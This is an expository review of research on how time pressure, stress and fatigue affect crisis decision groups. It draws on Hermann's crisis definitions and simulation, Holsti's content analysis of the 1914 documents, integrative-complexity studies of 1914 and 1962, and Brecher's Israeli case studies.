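# Time pressure, stress and fatigue in crisis decision groups

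## What does it mean to say that a crisis narrows options?

Research on crisis decision-making deals with how governments choose a course of action when a confrontation with another state threatens something they value and time is running out. Usually a small group decides, made up of a president or prime minister and some ministers, officers and advisers. In October 1962, after photographs showed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba, President Kennedy and his advisers weighed an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade, and within about a week settled on the blockade. Since the 1960s, political scientists and psychologists have asked whether working under such conditions makes groups think less well. Many have answered that a crisis narrows options, meaning roughly that the group considers fewer courses of action than it could and checks them less. Others have found that crisis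 groups search as well as usual, or better. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use the same words differently: "crisis" has several definitions, people use "stress" for at least three different causes, and "narrowing" can refer to at least five things.

### What counts as a crisis

The political scientist Charles Hermann, in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, restricts the time they have to respond "before the decision is transformed", and takes them by surprise. The decision is transformed when, after a certain point, they face a different and usually worse choice. In the Cuban missile crisis, that point came when the missiles became operational, because any attempt to remove them then risked a launch.

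Hermann cared mainly about how the deciders perceive these features, although he thought an outsider could measure them too. His two examples show why the difference between perceived and actual time matters. President Truman first met his advisers about the North Korean invasion on the evening of Sunday, 25 June 1950, and committed ground troops early on the following Friday. Kennedy's group had a few days more. Hermann judged that both groups thought they had very little time, and some evidence suggests that their perceptions of the time available differed more than the actual time did.

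*International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007), a dataset of 445 international crises, defines crisis differently. A state is in a crisis when its highest-level decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, are aware of "finite time for response", and see "a high probability of involvement in military hostilities". This definition drops Hermann's requirement of surprise, requires only that time be finite, not short, and adds that war must look likely. Hermann himself had dropped surprise as a necessary condition in a 1980 article, where he also replaced "high-priority goals" with "valued goals", as Brecher and Wilkenfeld noted in *Crises in World Politics* (1982).

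The choice of definition determines which cases a researcher studies. In June 1961 the Soviet Union gave the Western powers six months to take their troops out of Berlin. Hermann classed that ultimatum as a situation with extended time, so he did not count it as a crisis. Brecher and Wilkenfeld's condition on time would admit it, because six months is finite. Under their definition, a finding that crisis groups search well may therefore rest partly on cases that left plenty of time to search. Hermann's stricter definition also has a drawback. If every case combines a grave threat with a short deadline, researchers cannot tell which of the two impaired the group's decisions.

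Later definitions are broader. In *The Crisis Approach*, Boin and 't Hart define a crisis as an urgent threat to core values or life-sustaining functions that people must deal with under uncertainty. This covers floods, epidemics and financial collapses as well as confrontations between states. They also stress that a crisis is a shared perception, and that people may well dispute whether one exists. Hermann's definition better fits small groups deciding about war, but the point about perception holds whichever definition is used.

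### Threat, shortage of time and fatigue

In his research review *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, Alexander George (1986) named four characteristics of crises that put decision-makers under strain. A crisis threatens the country and also the leader's self-respect and political future, it comes as a surprise, and it requires, or seems to require, a quick decision. The fourth is that emotional strain and physical fatigue accumulate when a confrontation drags on, with few chances to rest.

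Felt threat, shortage of time and fatigue can occur separately and may not have the same effects. Writers often call all three "stress", which is a mistake when the question is what narrows options.

Hermann's scheme separates threat from time pressure. He sorted situations into eight types by threat, time and surprise, and compared a crisis with an "innovative" situation, which is just as threatening and unexpected but leaves more time. In February 1947, for example, the British government told Washington without warning that it would stop its financial aid to Greece within weeks. American officials used the following months for a broad rethinking that ended in the Marshall Plan. Hermann expected the threat in such a situation to make people search harder and be more open to new ideas. He offered this as a hypothesis, but if he is right, threat can widen the search when there is enough time.

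Some experimental evidence also supports treating stress and time pressure as separate causes. In Pursuit's *Stressed and rushed?*, researchers describe exposing 42 participants to the kind of acute stress people feel before a job interview. Stress alone had little or no effect on the quality of decisions, but stress combined with time pressure did have an effect. The sample is small and a mock interview is very different from a war cabinet, so the result supports little more than that separation. Laycock (2025), in *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, finds the experimental record on threat mixed, and suspects that one reason is that experimenters have produced threat indirectly, as a distraction from the decision instead of a consequence of it.

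Fatigue builds up more slowly than acute stress. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, distinguishes enduring stress from short, intense stress, under which people respond fast and think less about complexities. Days of danger, hardship, monotony and lost sleep make people less alert and less resistant to further stress.

When a crisis lasts for days, time pressure may ease because the deciders have more time to collect intelligence, call in specialists and get over the first shock. However, a two-week crisis can still contain several deadlines of a few hours each. Long hours and short nights also tire the deciders, so a group that was rushed but fresh on the first evening might be exhausted by the tenth, even if it is no longer rushed. A study that records only "high stress" on both evenings misses this difference.

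### How stress reaches the decision

George insisted that stress is not a property of an event. It is the anxiety or fear that a person feels on perceiving a severe threat to something he or she values, and two advisers reading the same cable may feel quite different amounts of it. Even then, anxiety does not act on the decision directly. George set out the route as a chain:

situation → perceived threat to values → anxiety or fear → coping pattern → information processing → choice

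Coping is the link that people tend to leave out. George used the term for everything a person does to manage the anxiety, from denial and withdrawal to planning and looking for facts. Irving Janis and Leon Mann built their model of decision-making around patterns of this kind. An unpromising first reaction need not last. When Chinese forces entered the Korean War, Truman impulsively blamed his Republican opponents, then settled down to deal with the problem. George thought that such defensive moves can even help, because they give a person time to regroup, but a sudden crisis that demands an immediate response may not allow that time.

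Information processing, the next link, consists of three tasks. *Search* means acquiring information, working out what is happening and finding or inventing possible responses. *Evaluation* means judging the probable consequences of each response and, where no response serves every interest at stake, deciding which interest to give up. *Choice* means selecting one course of action. Stress can impair any one of these tasks without impairing the others. For instance, a group may assemble a good list of responses but barely consider their consequences.

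Complexity, as well as fear, can lead to a poor search for options. George listed seven shortcuts that leaders use when a problem is too complicated, including historical analogy, reliance on ideology, and "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for stopping at the first option that is good enough. Even a calm leader may use one of these too soon and cut off analysis that advisers could have supplied.

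The chain describes one person, but George placed that person in a small group within a large organization, and argued that each level can make up for the failings of another or add to them. For example, leaders under stress may overlook some of the interests at stake, and a quarrel between departments can remind them of those interests.

George's scheme has a gap that matters for long crises. He counted fatigue among the sources of strain but left the effects of sleep deprivation out of his review because he lacked the specialist knowledge to assess them. In his scheme, every source of strain acts through perceived threat and anxiety. But a tired adviser can stop checking things without being afraid, so the scheme probably needs a direct link from fatigue to information processing.

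### Five kinds of narrowing

George also grouped the effects of acute stress on complex thinking under four headings. *Attention and perception* suffer, and people miss important aspects of the situation, overlook conflicts between their own goals, see fewer alternatives and fall back on familiar solutions. Thinking becomes more *rigid*, and people improvise less, rely more on stereotypes and are less open to unwelcome information. They are also less patient with ambiguity, which leads them to stop searching and decide too early. Their *perspective* shortens, and they give less attention to long-range consequences and side effects. Finally, they *shift the burden to the opponent*, believing that their own options are few and that the other side has the power to prevent disaster.

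The effects in George's summary are varied, and "narrowing" could describe most of them. The table separates five meanings of the word and lists the effects that fit each.

| Kind of narrowing | What an observer would have to find | Matching effects in George's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer options generated | The group proposes fewer courses of action, or more similar ones | Fewer perceived alternatives; familiar solutions; less improvisation |
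| Options dropped early | An option leaves the discussion before anyone has examined it | Impatience with ambiguity; premature decision |
| Shorter time horizon | Members discuss the coming days and neglect the coming years | Less attention to long-range consequences |
| Fewer people consulted | Fewer and more senior people take part | None, since the summary concerns thinking and not membership |
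| Less checking of sources | Members accept reports without asking where they came from or what contradicts them | Aspects of the situation escape scrutiny; less openness to unwelcome information |

Evidence that a crisis reduced the number of people making decisions is not evidence that it reduced the information they had. Hermann expected the highest officials to make the decision in a crisis and to bypass normal bureaucratic procedure. But George reports that organizations under stress tend to search for information more widely and intensively unless time is very short, so fewer people may be choosing from more material. According to Boin and 't Hart, many pivotal crisis decisions also emerge outside the small group at the top, in a network of agencies, and leaders often do better by delegating. A historian who counts only the people in the president's office could therefore wrongly conclude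 that fewer people were making decisions.

Counting the options that officials consider during a crisis can mislead, because they may have considered some beforehand. In early April 1948, after months of Soviet restrictions on traffic to Berlin, the American commander, General Clay, proposed an airlift in case the ground routes closed. When the Soviets began to stop traffic on 24 June, he called for an airlift to start the next day. Anyone who looks only at late June will find very little search for options, but officials had done some of the thinking in the spring. Hermann therefore treated the blockade as an anticipated situation rather than a crisis, and supposed that leaders who already had a plan would decide faster and consider fewer major alternatives.

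Believing that one has no options is different from having none. Ole Holsti found that European leaders in 1914 saw their own alternatives shrinking but thought their adversaries were free to act. A minister who says he has no choice is describing how the position feels to him, and one needs minutes or memoranda to establish whether his colleagues were considering other proposals.

Checking sources is perhaps the easiest of the five to overlook. A group can keep considering four options through a long meeting even though all four depend on the same unconfirmed report. The group would look thorough if judged by the number of options it considered. This matters when one of the sources is an AI system supplying assessments or recommendations, because the system could add options while members check less of the evidence behind them.

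Some narrowing is part of any decision, since every group has to end up with one course of action. The failure is premature closure, which means choosing before the group has looked at all the available options. George writes that the range of alternatives narrows under acute stress, "but not necessarily to the best option".

### The inverted U

The amount of threat may explain why it sometimes improves search and sometimes ruins it. Psychologists have long described the relation between stress and performance as an inverted U. People perform only moderately well under very little stress, become more alert and do better as stress rises, and get worse past some threshold. George accepted this as the general finding of the research, and it fits both the case studies in which crisis groups performed well and those in which they did not.

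He also thought the curve was of limited practical use. Its shape differs from person to person. The threshold at which stress starts to hurt performance also differs between tasks, so a level of stress that helps someone scan incoming reports might already hurt that person's ability to weigh a compromise. Even for the same person on the same task, the threshold changes with the day's circumstances. It also depends on who belongs to the group, what its rules are and how its leader runs it. Much of the evidence also comes from students doing fairly simple tasks alone, whereas senior politicians have usually spent a career learning to cope with hard decisions and have staffs to support them.

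To predict anything from the curve, one would need to know how much stress an adviser is under and where that adviser's threshold lies for the particular task, group and day. Historians know neither. George noted that even the detailed case studies from Brecher's project could not measure individual policymakers' stress directly, which made it hard to tell moderate stress from acute. It is then tempting to infer that stress was moderate if the group decided well and excessive if it decided badly, but this explains nothing because it makes the curve fit every case.

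George wrote that performance falls when stress passes a certain magnitude *and duration*. Including duration also makes it hard to separate the effects of stress from those of fatigue. A group that does worse on the tenth day may have crossed a threshold of fear, or it may be less frightened than on the first day but badly short of sleep.

George suggested a more practical approach, which was to list the tasks that any sound decision process has to perform and look for the ones that people skipped or did poorly. This shows what went wrong but not why, as George acknowledged, because rivalry between departments can produce the same failures as acute stress. To show that a crisis narrowed a group's options, a researcher also needs to compare the group's decisions with its own on a calmer matter, or with those of similar groups that had more time or sleep.

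## What did Holsti find in the records of 1914 and 1962?

On 28 June 1914 an assassin shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia, Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and by 4 August France and Britain were at war as well. The great powers' papers from those weeks were later published in large collections. They form an unusually full record of what leaders on both sides were writing during a crisis, and a group at Stanford University searched them for effects of stress. In *The 1914 Case*, Ole Holsti (1965) asked whether rising stress changed how leaders saw time, how they saw the choices open to each side, and how messages flowed between them.

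### From dispatches to numbers

Holsti worked from collections of Austro-Hungarian, German, Russian, French and British documents. They include none from Serbia, which was at the center of the dispute. The collections contain telegrams between capitals and internal government papers, such as the minutes of Sir Eyre Crowe at the British Foreign Office and the notes that Kaiser Wilhelm II wrote in the margins of documents. Coders looked for statements about time and about alternatives, and noted whether the alternatives were those of the writer's own country, an ally or an adversary. The coders mostly agreed with one another, with a reliability of 0.87, where 1 would be complete agreement.

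Holsti kept the Stanford group's division of the 1914 crisis into twelve periods, each with roughly the same volume of documents. The early periods are therefore longer than those just before the war.

Stress was harder to measure. Wilfried Vanderelst, who applied the same approach to the Spanish-American War in the thesis *An Analysis of Crisis Decision-Making* (1969), explains that the 1914 researchers inferred rising stress from increasing emotion in leaders' statements. In the statistical tests, however, Holsti used dates as a proxy for stress, comparing the periods from 27 June to 28 July, the day Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, with those from 29 July to 4 August. The early papers do read as calmer. Sir Arthur Nicolson, a senior British official, expected the storm to "blow over", and as late as 28 July the Kaiser thought every reason for war had gone.

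Both ways of measuring stress have a weakness. If coders score both emotion and perceived alternatives from the same telegram, one agitated writer raises both scores. Stress was also not the only difference between the last week and the earlier ones, because by then one war had begun and armies were mobilizing.

For several of his hypotheses, Holsti ranked the twelve periods, for example by how often leaders treated time as important, and applied the Mann–Whitney U test. U counts the pairs of early and late periods that rank in the opposite order to the one predicted, so a lower U means a clearer difference. If five periods were late and seven early, there would be 35 pairs to compare. U would be 0 if every late period scored higher than every early one, and chance alone would produce that arrangement once in 792 orderings. But the calculation assumes that the periods are independent, and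 neighbouring days in a crisis resemble each other. Any measure that rose steadily through July would give a low U, whether or not stress contributed to the rise.

### What leaders wrote about time and choice

The hypotheses on time were that, as stress increases, leaders give time more weight in their decisions and become more concerned with the immediate than the distant future. In Vanderelst's account of the reasoning, time pressure and stress reinforce each other, since an ultimatum raises stress and stress distorts the sense of time. Leaders who fear disaster this week also see little point in planning for next year until they have dealt with the immediate problem.

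The 1914 record supports the emphasis on time. On 29 July the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned Germany that if British interests came to require intervention, "the decision would have to be very rapid". Austrian officials had also argued that time was against them, but they were thinking in years rather than the days or hours that concerned Grey. Their chief of staff, Conrad, compared the odds of war in 1914 with those in 1908–09 and 1912–13, and called the present a sheer gamble.

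Holsti also hypothesized that leaders under stress see their own options as narrowing and their adversaries' options as widening, and he again found the contrast he expected. At the end of July, the Kaiser telegraphed Tsar Nicholas II that he would not be responsible for the coming disaster, and added, "In this moment it still lies in your power to avert it." A coding scheme that separates one's own alternatives from the adversary's would count the remaining choice as entirely Russia's.

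The Tsar, however, had described his own position in the same way. In his first telegram he had said that he would presumably be *forced* to take measures that would lead to a European war. The Kaiser read this as a choice by the Tsar, commenting that he himself must then mobilize too, and that Nicholas "takes the responsibility upon himself".

Writers tended to describe allies as they described themselves. One German document stated that Austria-Hungary could only use heavy pressure or military measures, unless it gave up its standing as a great power. Adversaries seemed to have easy remedies. German documents claimed that Grey could preserve peace just by telling France and Russia not to mobilize. Grey thought that mediation could begin as soon as Germany would "press the button".

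Vanderelst explains the pattern with the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against what one knows. Leaders who know that their policy leads to war, and that war means destruction, can ease the discomfort by deciding that only the other side can prevent the war. A more ordinary explanation is that ministers know their own government's constraints in detail and hardly know the other government's at all. This is as true in a quiet month as in a crisis, so only the change over time ties the pattern to stress, which is why the division into periods matters.

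David Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found a similar asymmetry by a different method. He examined how British and German newspapers and diplomatic documents in 1914 reported or paraphrased each side's statements. The reports exaggerated the language of power in the other side's statements and played it down in their own side's, and the gap widened as the crisis went on. Readers would have seen more threat than the original statements contained.

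The remaining hypotheses dealt with communication, including the load on channels and how stereotyped messages become. Messages did come faster, as the twelve periods suggest, since each period contains the same amount of paper but covers a shorter stretch of time than the last. Part of the increase may be due to the editors of the collections, who had reason to print the records of the final days more fully. A rise in volume also does not show that officials had more than they could handle. Holsti recognized that this hypothesis needs a numerical definition of "overload" and discussed the problem, but did not solve it.

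### Did they mean it?

A government that is about to fight has good reason to write that it had no choice. It may have written its papers to persuade parliament, allies and historians, in which case the coders measured its arguments and learned nothing about anyone's thinking. The economist Thomas Schelling described another motive, which is that a leader can gain an advantage by giving up his freedom to act, because the opponent then has the last chance to avoid war. The messages between the Kaiser and the Tsar look very much like this tactic.

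Holsti raised both possibilities himself. To address the first, he looked separately at the most private documents, those meant to circulate only within each group of decision-makers. The Kaiser's marginal notes, for example, were not written for a foreign audience. On the findings Holsti reported, these private documents did not differ materially from the whole set. This is a good answer, but the writers may still have been justifying themselves to their colleagues or to themselves.

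Holsti answered the second point by saying that the generals acted as if the words were true. The Russian foreign minister, Sazonov, and a general pressed the hesitating Tsar into ordering general mobilization. Sazonov then telephoned the order to the chief of staff and told him he could now "smash the telephone". The German chief of staff, Moltke, wired Vienna to stand firm and mobilize against Russia at once, while his own government was belatedly trying to restrain Austria-Hungary. Conrad ordered mobilization a day early in case Emperor Francis Joseph had second thoughts.

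These episodes show that nobody was merely bluffing. They also complicate the psychological explanation, because in each of them an official was deliberately removing someone else's options. Sazonov, for example, wanted the telephone out of use so that the Tsar could not change his mind. If the next day's papers contain fewer alternatives, part of the reduction comes from that manoeuvre and can be explained without stress.

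The sociologist Theodore Abel, whom Holsti cited as a contrary view, went further and concluded in 1941 that governments decide on war well before it breaks out, after careful calculation and never in a burst of emotion. If that were true of 1914, the language of necessity in the last week would be a cover for decisions already made. The German evidence fits this badly, because at least some of the leaders had not settled the matter. German leaders knew that they could not win a war on two fronts. On 30 July their chancellor, Bethmann-Hollweg, was urging Vienna to accept mediation, and the Kaiser tried to change the war plan at the last minute.

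### Were the options really gone?

The leaders of 1914 may have said they had few alternatives because they did have few. Their mobilization plans were rigid. Russia's generals had no plan for mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone, so they opposed the partial mobilization that might have alarmed Germany less. One of them, General Dobrorolski, said that once the moment to mobilize is chosen "there is no going back". When the Kaiser asked to attack only in the east, Moltke answered that an army of a million could not be improvised. Holsti accepted that the plans contributed to leaders' belief that only one course remained.

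This objection changes what the data can show, because a leader's accurate report of a real constraint is not evidence of impaired thinking. The Kaiser's request also shows that someone was still proposing alternatives in the last days. In terms of the five kinds of narrowing, it was an option that a leader generated and an adviser ruled out as infeasible.

The timetables can explain why leaders felt bound, but not why they thought their adversaries were free, since the adversaries had timetables too. Nor do they explain why, in the final week, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies had both the ability and the intention to launch a sudden attack that would cripple their power to strike back. No state could do this in 1914, so leaders had more time than they thought. Holsti concluded from this that weapons allowing a government to wait do not help deterrence unless its leaders think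 waiting is advantageous and believe that the adversary thinks the same.

The mobilization of Russia's Baltic fleet is another example of the same fear. On 25 July the Tsar reviewed his ministers' resolution to mobilize several military districts and the Black Sea fleet, and added "and Baltic" by hand. None of the ministers pointed out that mobilizing the Baltic fleet was a hostile act towards Germany. The Russian fleet was no match for the German navy, but the Kaiser seems to have felt threatened. When Bethmann-Hollweg asked him to leave the German fleet in Norway, he replied that Russian torpedo boats could close the straits out of the Baltic within sixteen hours, and ordered the fleet to Kiel. The failure to check the Tsar's addition had serious effects, but it happened four days before the period counted as high stress in the tests, so it is only weak evidence that stress was to blame.

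### October 1962

Holsti and his colleagues soon turned to the Cuban missile crisis, which ended without war, and he compared it with 1914 in a 1972 book. The first contrast was in how the leaders used their time. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, a study of how Kennedy put pressure on the Soviet Union, reports that intelligence specialists expected the missiles to be ready to fire in about ten days, and that one of Kennedy's first decisions was not to let anyone hurry him. In 1914, twelve days passed between Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia and Britain's declaration of war, so the two sets of leaders had about the same amount of time. But Kennedy could spend the first week deliberating in secret, before Moscow knew that he had found the missiles, an advantage nobody in Europe had once the ultimatum was public.

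The Americans also kept more options under discussion. Several advisers at first favoured an air strike, but Kennedy asked for other alternatives. In 1914 each side assumed that the other had choices, whereas in 1962 Kennedy's group worried that Khrushchev might have too few. The blockade gave him time to think and let his ships turn round without a shot being fired. Winter found that reports in 1914 exaggerated the other side's language of power and muted their own side's, but that American and Soviet newspapers in 1962 did not. He had only newspapers for 1962, so it is uncertain whether the diplomats' own papers would show the same pattern.

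Two cases are not enough to show that stress caused the war in 1914 or that calm deliberation kept the peace in 1962, because the crises differed in other ways. In 1962 nuclear weapons gave both sides an overwhelming reason to stop, and no mobilization plan forced Kennedy to act from one day to the next. Only two superpowers were bargaining, compared with five great powers and their alliances in 1914. Any of these differences could explain why one crisis ended in war and the other did not. Several could also have made it easier to deliberate well in 1962, so the better deliberation may have been a result of the easier situation. Accounts of 1962 may also overstate the quality of the deliberation, since people who avoid a catastrophe tend to remember their meetings as wise.

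In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti granted that a social scientist might reject his hypotheses if later research found the pattern of 1914 in only one crisis out of ten. But he argued that one in ten would give little cause for complacency to anyone relying on nuclear deterrence. That is a good reason to worry about 1914, but it does not show that stress was the cause. Showing that requires more cases, and later researchers supplied several by testing the same hypotheses on other crises.

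### Scoring the structure of an argument

Leaders' statements are also hard to measure, however many crises a study includes. David McCormick (1975), in *Decisions, Events and Perceptions in International Crises*, tried to measure threat and time pressure in the public statements of Israeli leaders around the wars of 1967 and 1973. Perceived threat rose sharply several days before both wars, but his measure of time pressure was too insensitive to be useful. He noted that speakers can deceive researchers who code what they deliberately convey. Scoring the words they choose makes their feelings harder to hide but misses large differences in meaning.

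In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises* (1977), the psychologists Peter Suedfeld and Philip Tetlock measured the structure of a text instead. According to the University of British Columbia's page *Suedfeld's Integrative Complexity Research*, the measure covers two features of the form of a person's thought, not its content. *Differentiation* is recognizing that an issue has more than one dimension, and *integration* is recognizing connections between those dimensions.

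Three invented sentences show what scorers look for. "Russia is arming, so we must arm" contains one viewpoint. "Russia may be arming against us, or it may only be guarding against Austria" distinguishes two. "If Austria stops at Belgrade, it gets its guarantee and Russia loses its reason to arm" connects two interests in one proposal. The scale usually runs from 1, for a text that neither distinguishes viewpoints nor connects them, to 7. An argument can score high and still be wrong or insincere, and the second sentence, for example, could be a delaying tactic.

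Suedfeld and Tetlock scored the complexity of diplomatic communications from two crises that led to war, in 1914 and 1950, and three that ended peacefully, in 1911, 1948 and 1962. Complexity was significantly lower in the crises that ended in war. It fell as the climax of the 1914 crisis approached, which agrees with the earlier content analysis, but the two studies used overlapping documents, so they are not independent evidence. The 1962 result is harder to reconcile with a simple theory that danger makes thinking cruder, because complexity rose as the climax approached.

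Other studies found a similar pattern. *War Motives*, a set of slides on the language of governments before war, reports that, in nine pairs of crises, complexity was higher in those that ended peacefully. In *War, Peace, and Integrative Complexity*, Suedfeld, Tetlock and Carmenza Ramirez (1977) scored the complexity of speeches on the Middle East at the UN General Assembly from twenty of the years between 1947 and 1976. Complexity fell significantly in the months before the wars of 1948, 1956, 1967 and 1973, though there were exceptions. These studies answer the objection about numbers better than 1914 and 1962 alone can. According to *The cognitive processing of politics and politicians* (2010), a review of more than thirty years of such research, most of the early studies came from one author and his students, so other researchers needed to test the pattern.

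More cases do not show whether falling complexity in leaders' messages contributes to the decision to fight or results from it. Leaders who have decided to fight no longer need to discuss the other side's interests, so their messages become simpler. If that is the explanation, the decline would be just as useful as a warning of war, but it would provide little evidence about whether stress had damaged anyone's judgment.

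### Kennedy's advisers in private

The missile crisis can be studied more closely because records survive of what American leaders told one another. In *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1995), Karen Guttieri, Michael Wallace and Peter Suedfeld scored the leaders' remarks and found that complexity stayed moderate even at the most dangerous moments. It did not differ significantly between "hawks", who favoured force, and "doves", who favoured restraint. Either the two groups were less divided than is usually thought, or people can disagree strongly about what to do while reasoning in equally complex ways.

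In 1962, leaders' private statements were significantly more complex than their public ones. This bears directly on Holsti's defence of his sources. He found that private and public papers from 1914 gave much the same picture of time and alternatives. The two measures differ, so one result does not refute the other, but a study that scores only speeches or published notes will probably make leaders' thinking look simpler than it was. The messages of 1914 and the conversations of 1962 are not equivalent evidence, and comparing them will favour the leaders of 1962.

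Guttieri and colleagues thought the changes during the crisis were compatible with two models. In the *cognitive manager* model, people put more effort into a problem when it seems important enough and cut back when other demands compete for their attention. In the *disruptive stress* model, severe or prolonged stress uses up the resources that complex thinking requires. Both models allow complexity to rise under a serious challenge, but the first explains a later fall as a choice and the second as a loss of capacity. Thirteen days of moderate scores are not enough to choose between them. The scores also do not measure how well anyone checked the facts, so they cannot rule out exhaustion among Kennedy's advisers.

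The effect of threat looks different again in a larger dataset. In *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, Morrison (2023) examined leaders of three great powers across many international crises. Their complexity during a crisis tended to be *higher* when they faced a threat of grave damage or to their country's existence, and lower when a violent event had triggered the crisis. Leaders who scored low responded in more extreme ways, but that relationship was no longer significant once Morrison accounted for how violent the trigger was and how grave the threat. The situation might therefore explain both the simple language and the extreme response.

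Studies of this size depend on software to score the texts. Suedfeld (2010), in *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology*, found that automated scoring lost enough accuracy to justify slower human scoring when the aim is to forecast how a crisis will end. Morrison's correlations may therefore change with better scoring, but for now they count against treating "threat" as a single cause of narrowed thinking. An attack that has already begun seems to affect leaders' thinking differently from a grave danger they can still avert. Europe's leaders faced both at once in the last week of July 1914.

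## Do Hermann's simulations and Brecher's case studies agree?

In July 1914 a grave threat and a short deadline arrived together, and historians cannot separate their effects by reading more documents. Charles Hermann tried to separate them in a simulation, published as *Crises in Foreign Policy* (1969), by giving some groups both and other groups only one. Michael Brecher followed real governments from the first sign of danger until the tension had passed, so that he could compare the same leaders at different levels of stress. They reached opposite results on whether fewer people decide in a crisis, and neither found clear evidence that leaders consider fewer options.

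### Petty officers as heads of government

Hermann used the Inter-Nation Simulation, a game in which players run the governments of invented countries and deal with one another over several rounds. Nobayashi (野林), in *国際危機研究の枠組* ("A Framework for Research on International Crises"), describes the set-up and lists the results. In the autumn of 1963, 325 US Navy petty officers took part in eleven runs, about thirty to a run. Each government had a central decision-maker and colleagues responsible for domestic, foreign and military affairs.

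Each run lasted seven periods, and Hermann introduced the situations he wanted to study in the last one. The threat to the government's goals was high or low, the time to respond was short or extended, and the event was either a surprise or anticipated. He used the players' written messages, recordings of their meetings and questionnaires to test 26 hypotheses about how crisis decisions differ from other decisions.

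Hermann drew the three contrasts as a cube. Each dimension is a scale, each corner is one combination of extremes, and real situations lie somewhere inside. The last column of the table gives his hypotheses, not findings, about each corner.

| Situation | Threat | Time | Anticipated? | Expected decision process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | High | Short | No | Top officials decide on little new information and lean on analogies |
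| Innovative | High | Extended | No | Officials search widely and are open to new ideas |
| Reflexive | High | Short | Yes | Officials make small changes to an existing plan |
| Deliberative | High | Extended | Yes | Agencies bargain hard over rival proposals |
| Inertia | Low | Extended | No | Offices discuss the matter and often decide nothing |
| Circumstantial | Low | Short | No | The outcome depends on what else is going on |
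| Routinized | Low | Extended | Yes | Lower and middle officials follow established procedure |
| Administrative | Low | Short | Yes | Middle-level officials search little, and act only if confident |

The loss of an American U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union on 1 May 1960 was close to an administrative situation. Officials in Washington had anticipated this possibility and assumed that the Soviets would find no solid evidence of the plane's mission, so the threat seemed low. Time was short because a cover story would be less believable after Moscow made specific charges. The officials released a prepared story from the files and repeated it after the Soviets announced that they had shot down a spy plane. Then the Soviets produced the pilot. The officials had searched very little and trusted their story for too long, even though the situation had not seemed especially dangerous to them.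 Limited search therefore does not by itself show that a crisis has impaired anyone's thinking.

### What the simulation confirmed

Hermann's data confirmed 13 of the 26 hypotheses and did not confirm 10. For the other three, different kinds of evidence, such as messages and questionnaires, produced inconsistent results.

Two of those three hypotheses were about options. Hermann had expected players in a crisis to search less for alternative solutions and to identify fewer of them, but the evidence was mixed. He had also expected them to search less for information to define the situation, and the data did not confirm this either. The data did support his hypothesis that authority contracts, so that fewer people take part in the decision.

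Hermann's simulations confirmed the hypotheses that players in a crisis would agree more often about which national goals the situation affected, have less confidence that their decision would protect those goals, and look harder for support once they had made it. The simulations also confirmed that players would send more messages within their own government, but not that they would send more to other governments.

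Nobayashi thinks the results on options and confidence count against Theodore Abel's view that governments go to war only after careful calculation. This conclusion seems too strong. Two of the three hypotheses Nobayashi relies on are the inconsistent ones, and people can lack confidence in a decision because they have thought about it carefully.

The inconsistency may come from how people remember meetings. A player could hear four proposals discussed and recall only the two that anyone took seriously. A recording would then show no narrowing of options, while a questionnaire would show a good deal. Both would be accurate, because the recording measures what the group proposed and the questionnaire measures what one member remembered.

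Hermann also tested whether the cube was useful. High threat combined with either a short deadline or surprise produced a decision process very different from that in the other five kinds of situation. This groups the innovative and reflexive corners with the crisis corner. It also complicates his expectation that in the innovative corner, where a threatening surprise comes with plenty of time, the extra time gives a group the chance for fresh thinking. Threat mattered most, and neither a short deadline nor surprise was indispensable. However, the simulation did not separate the three conditions cleanly. Brecher cites Hermann's report that decision time and threat were significantly correlated in it, while surprise was related to neither.

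Petty officers in a game also differ from ministers in a way that could affect the one clear result. They work in a chain of command every day, so they may pass hard decisions upwards more readily than politicians with their own departments and ambitions. Hermann's instructions were meant to create two working pairs in each government, one of them linking the officials for foreign and military affairs. Judging by the volume of messages, only the pair that included the central decision-maker formed, and most communication went to that person. Hermann compared crises with non-crises in the same game, so this habit cannot explain the whole difference between them, but a group that already sends most of its messages to one person is close to letting that person decide alone.

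### Israel in 1967 and 1973

*Crisis Management* (Boin, 2008) reprints the 1979 article in which Brecher set out his model and tested it on two Israeli crises. In May 1967 Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and Israel struck first in early June, after a crisis of about three weeks. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked on Yom Kippur, before Israel had fully mobilized.

Brecher's model begins with a change inside or outside a state. Leaders then perceive one or more of the three conditions in his definition of a crisis: threat, limited time and likely war. They respond with four kinds of coping: looking for information, consulting people, forming a group to decide, and considering alternatives. The group's choice changes the situation, and the sequence starts again. Leaders perceive only a threat in the pre-crisis period and all three conditions in the crisis period.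 These perceptions weaken in the post-crisis period.

In the model, time pressure depends on how much time leaders have relative to how much they need. A 48-hour deadline hardly affects leaders who can settle the matter in 24 hours, but it puts severe pressure on leaders who need 96.

Brecher used "stress" as shorthand for the three perceptions, whereas George used it for the anxiety they produce. Brecher measured the perceptions by analysing about 100,000 words of leaders' statements for each crisis. He then listed 57 decisions, 26 in the first crisis and 31 in the second. He and another specialist on Israel independently coded each decision, and agreed on average 85 per cent of the time.

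He also collected 23 hypotheses from earlier research, most of it on 1914, the Korean decision of 1950 and the Cuban missile crisis, and checked them against Israel's behaviour. More than two-thirds held. This sounds like strong support for the older literature, but the six that failed in one or both crises include most of the claims about bad decision-making. They were:

- decision-making becomes more centralized;
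- decision groups become smaller;
- ad hoc groups tend to make the decisions;
- leaders choose before they have processed adequate information, which is premature closure;
- choices become less correct as time pressure grows;
- leaders choose without adequately assessing the consequences.

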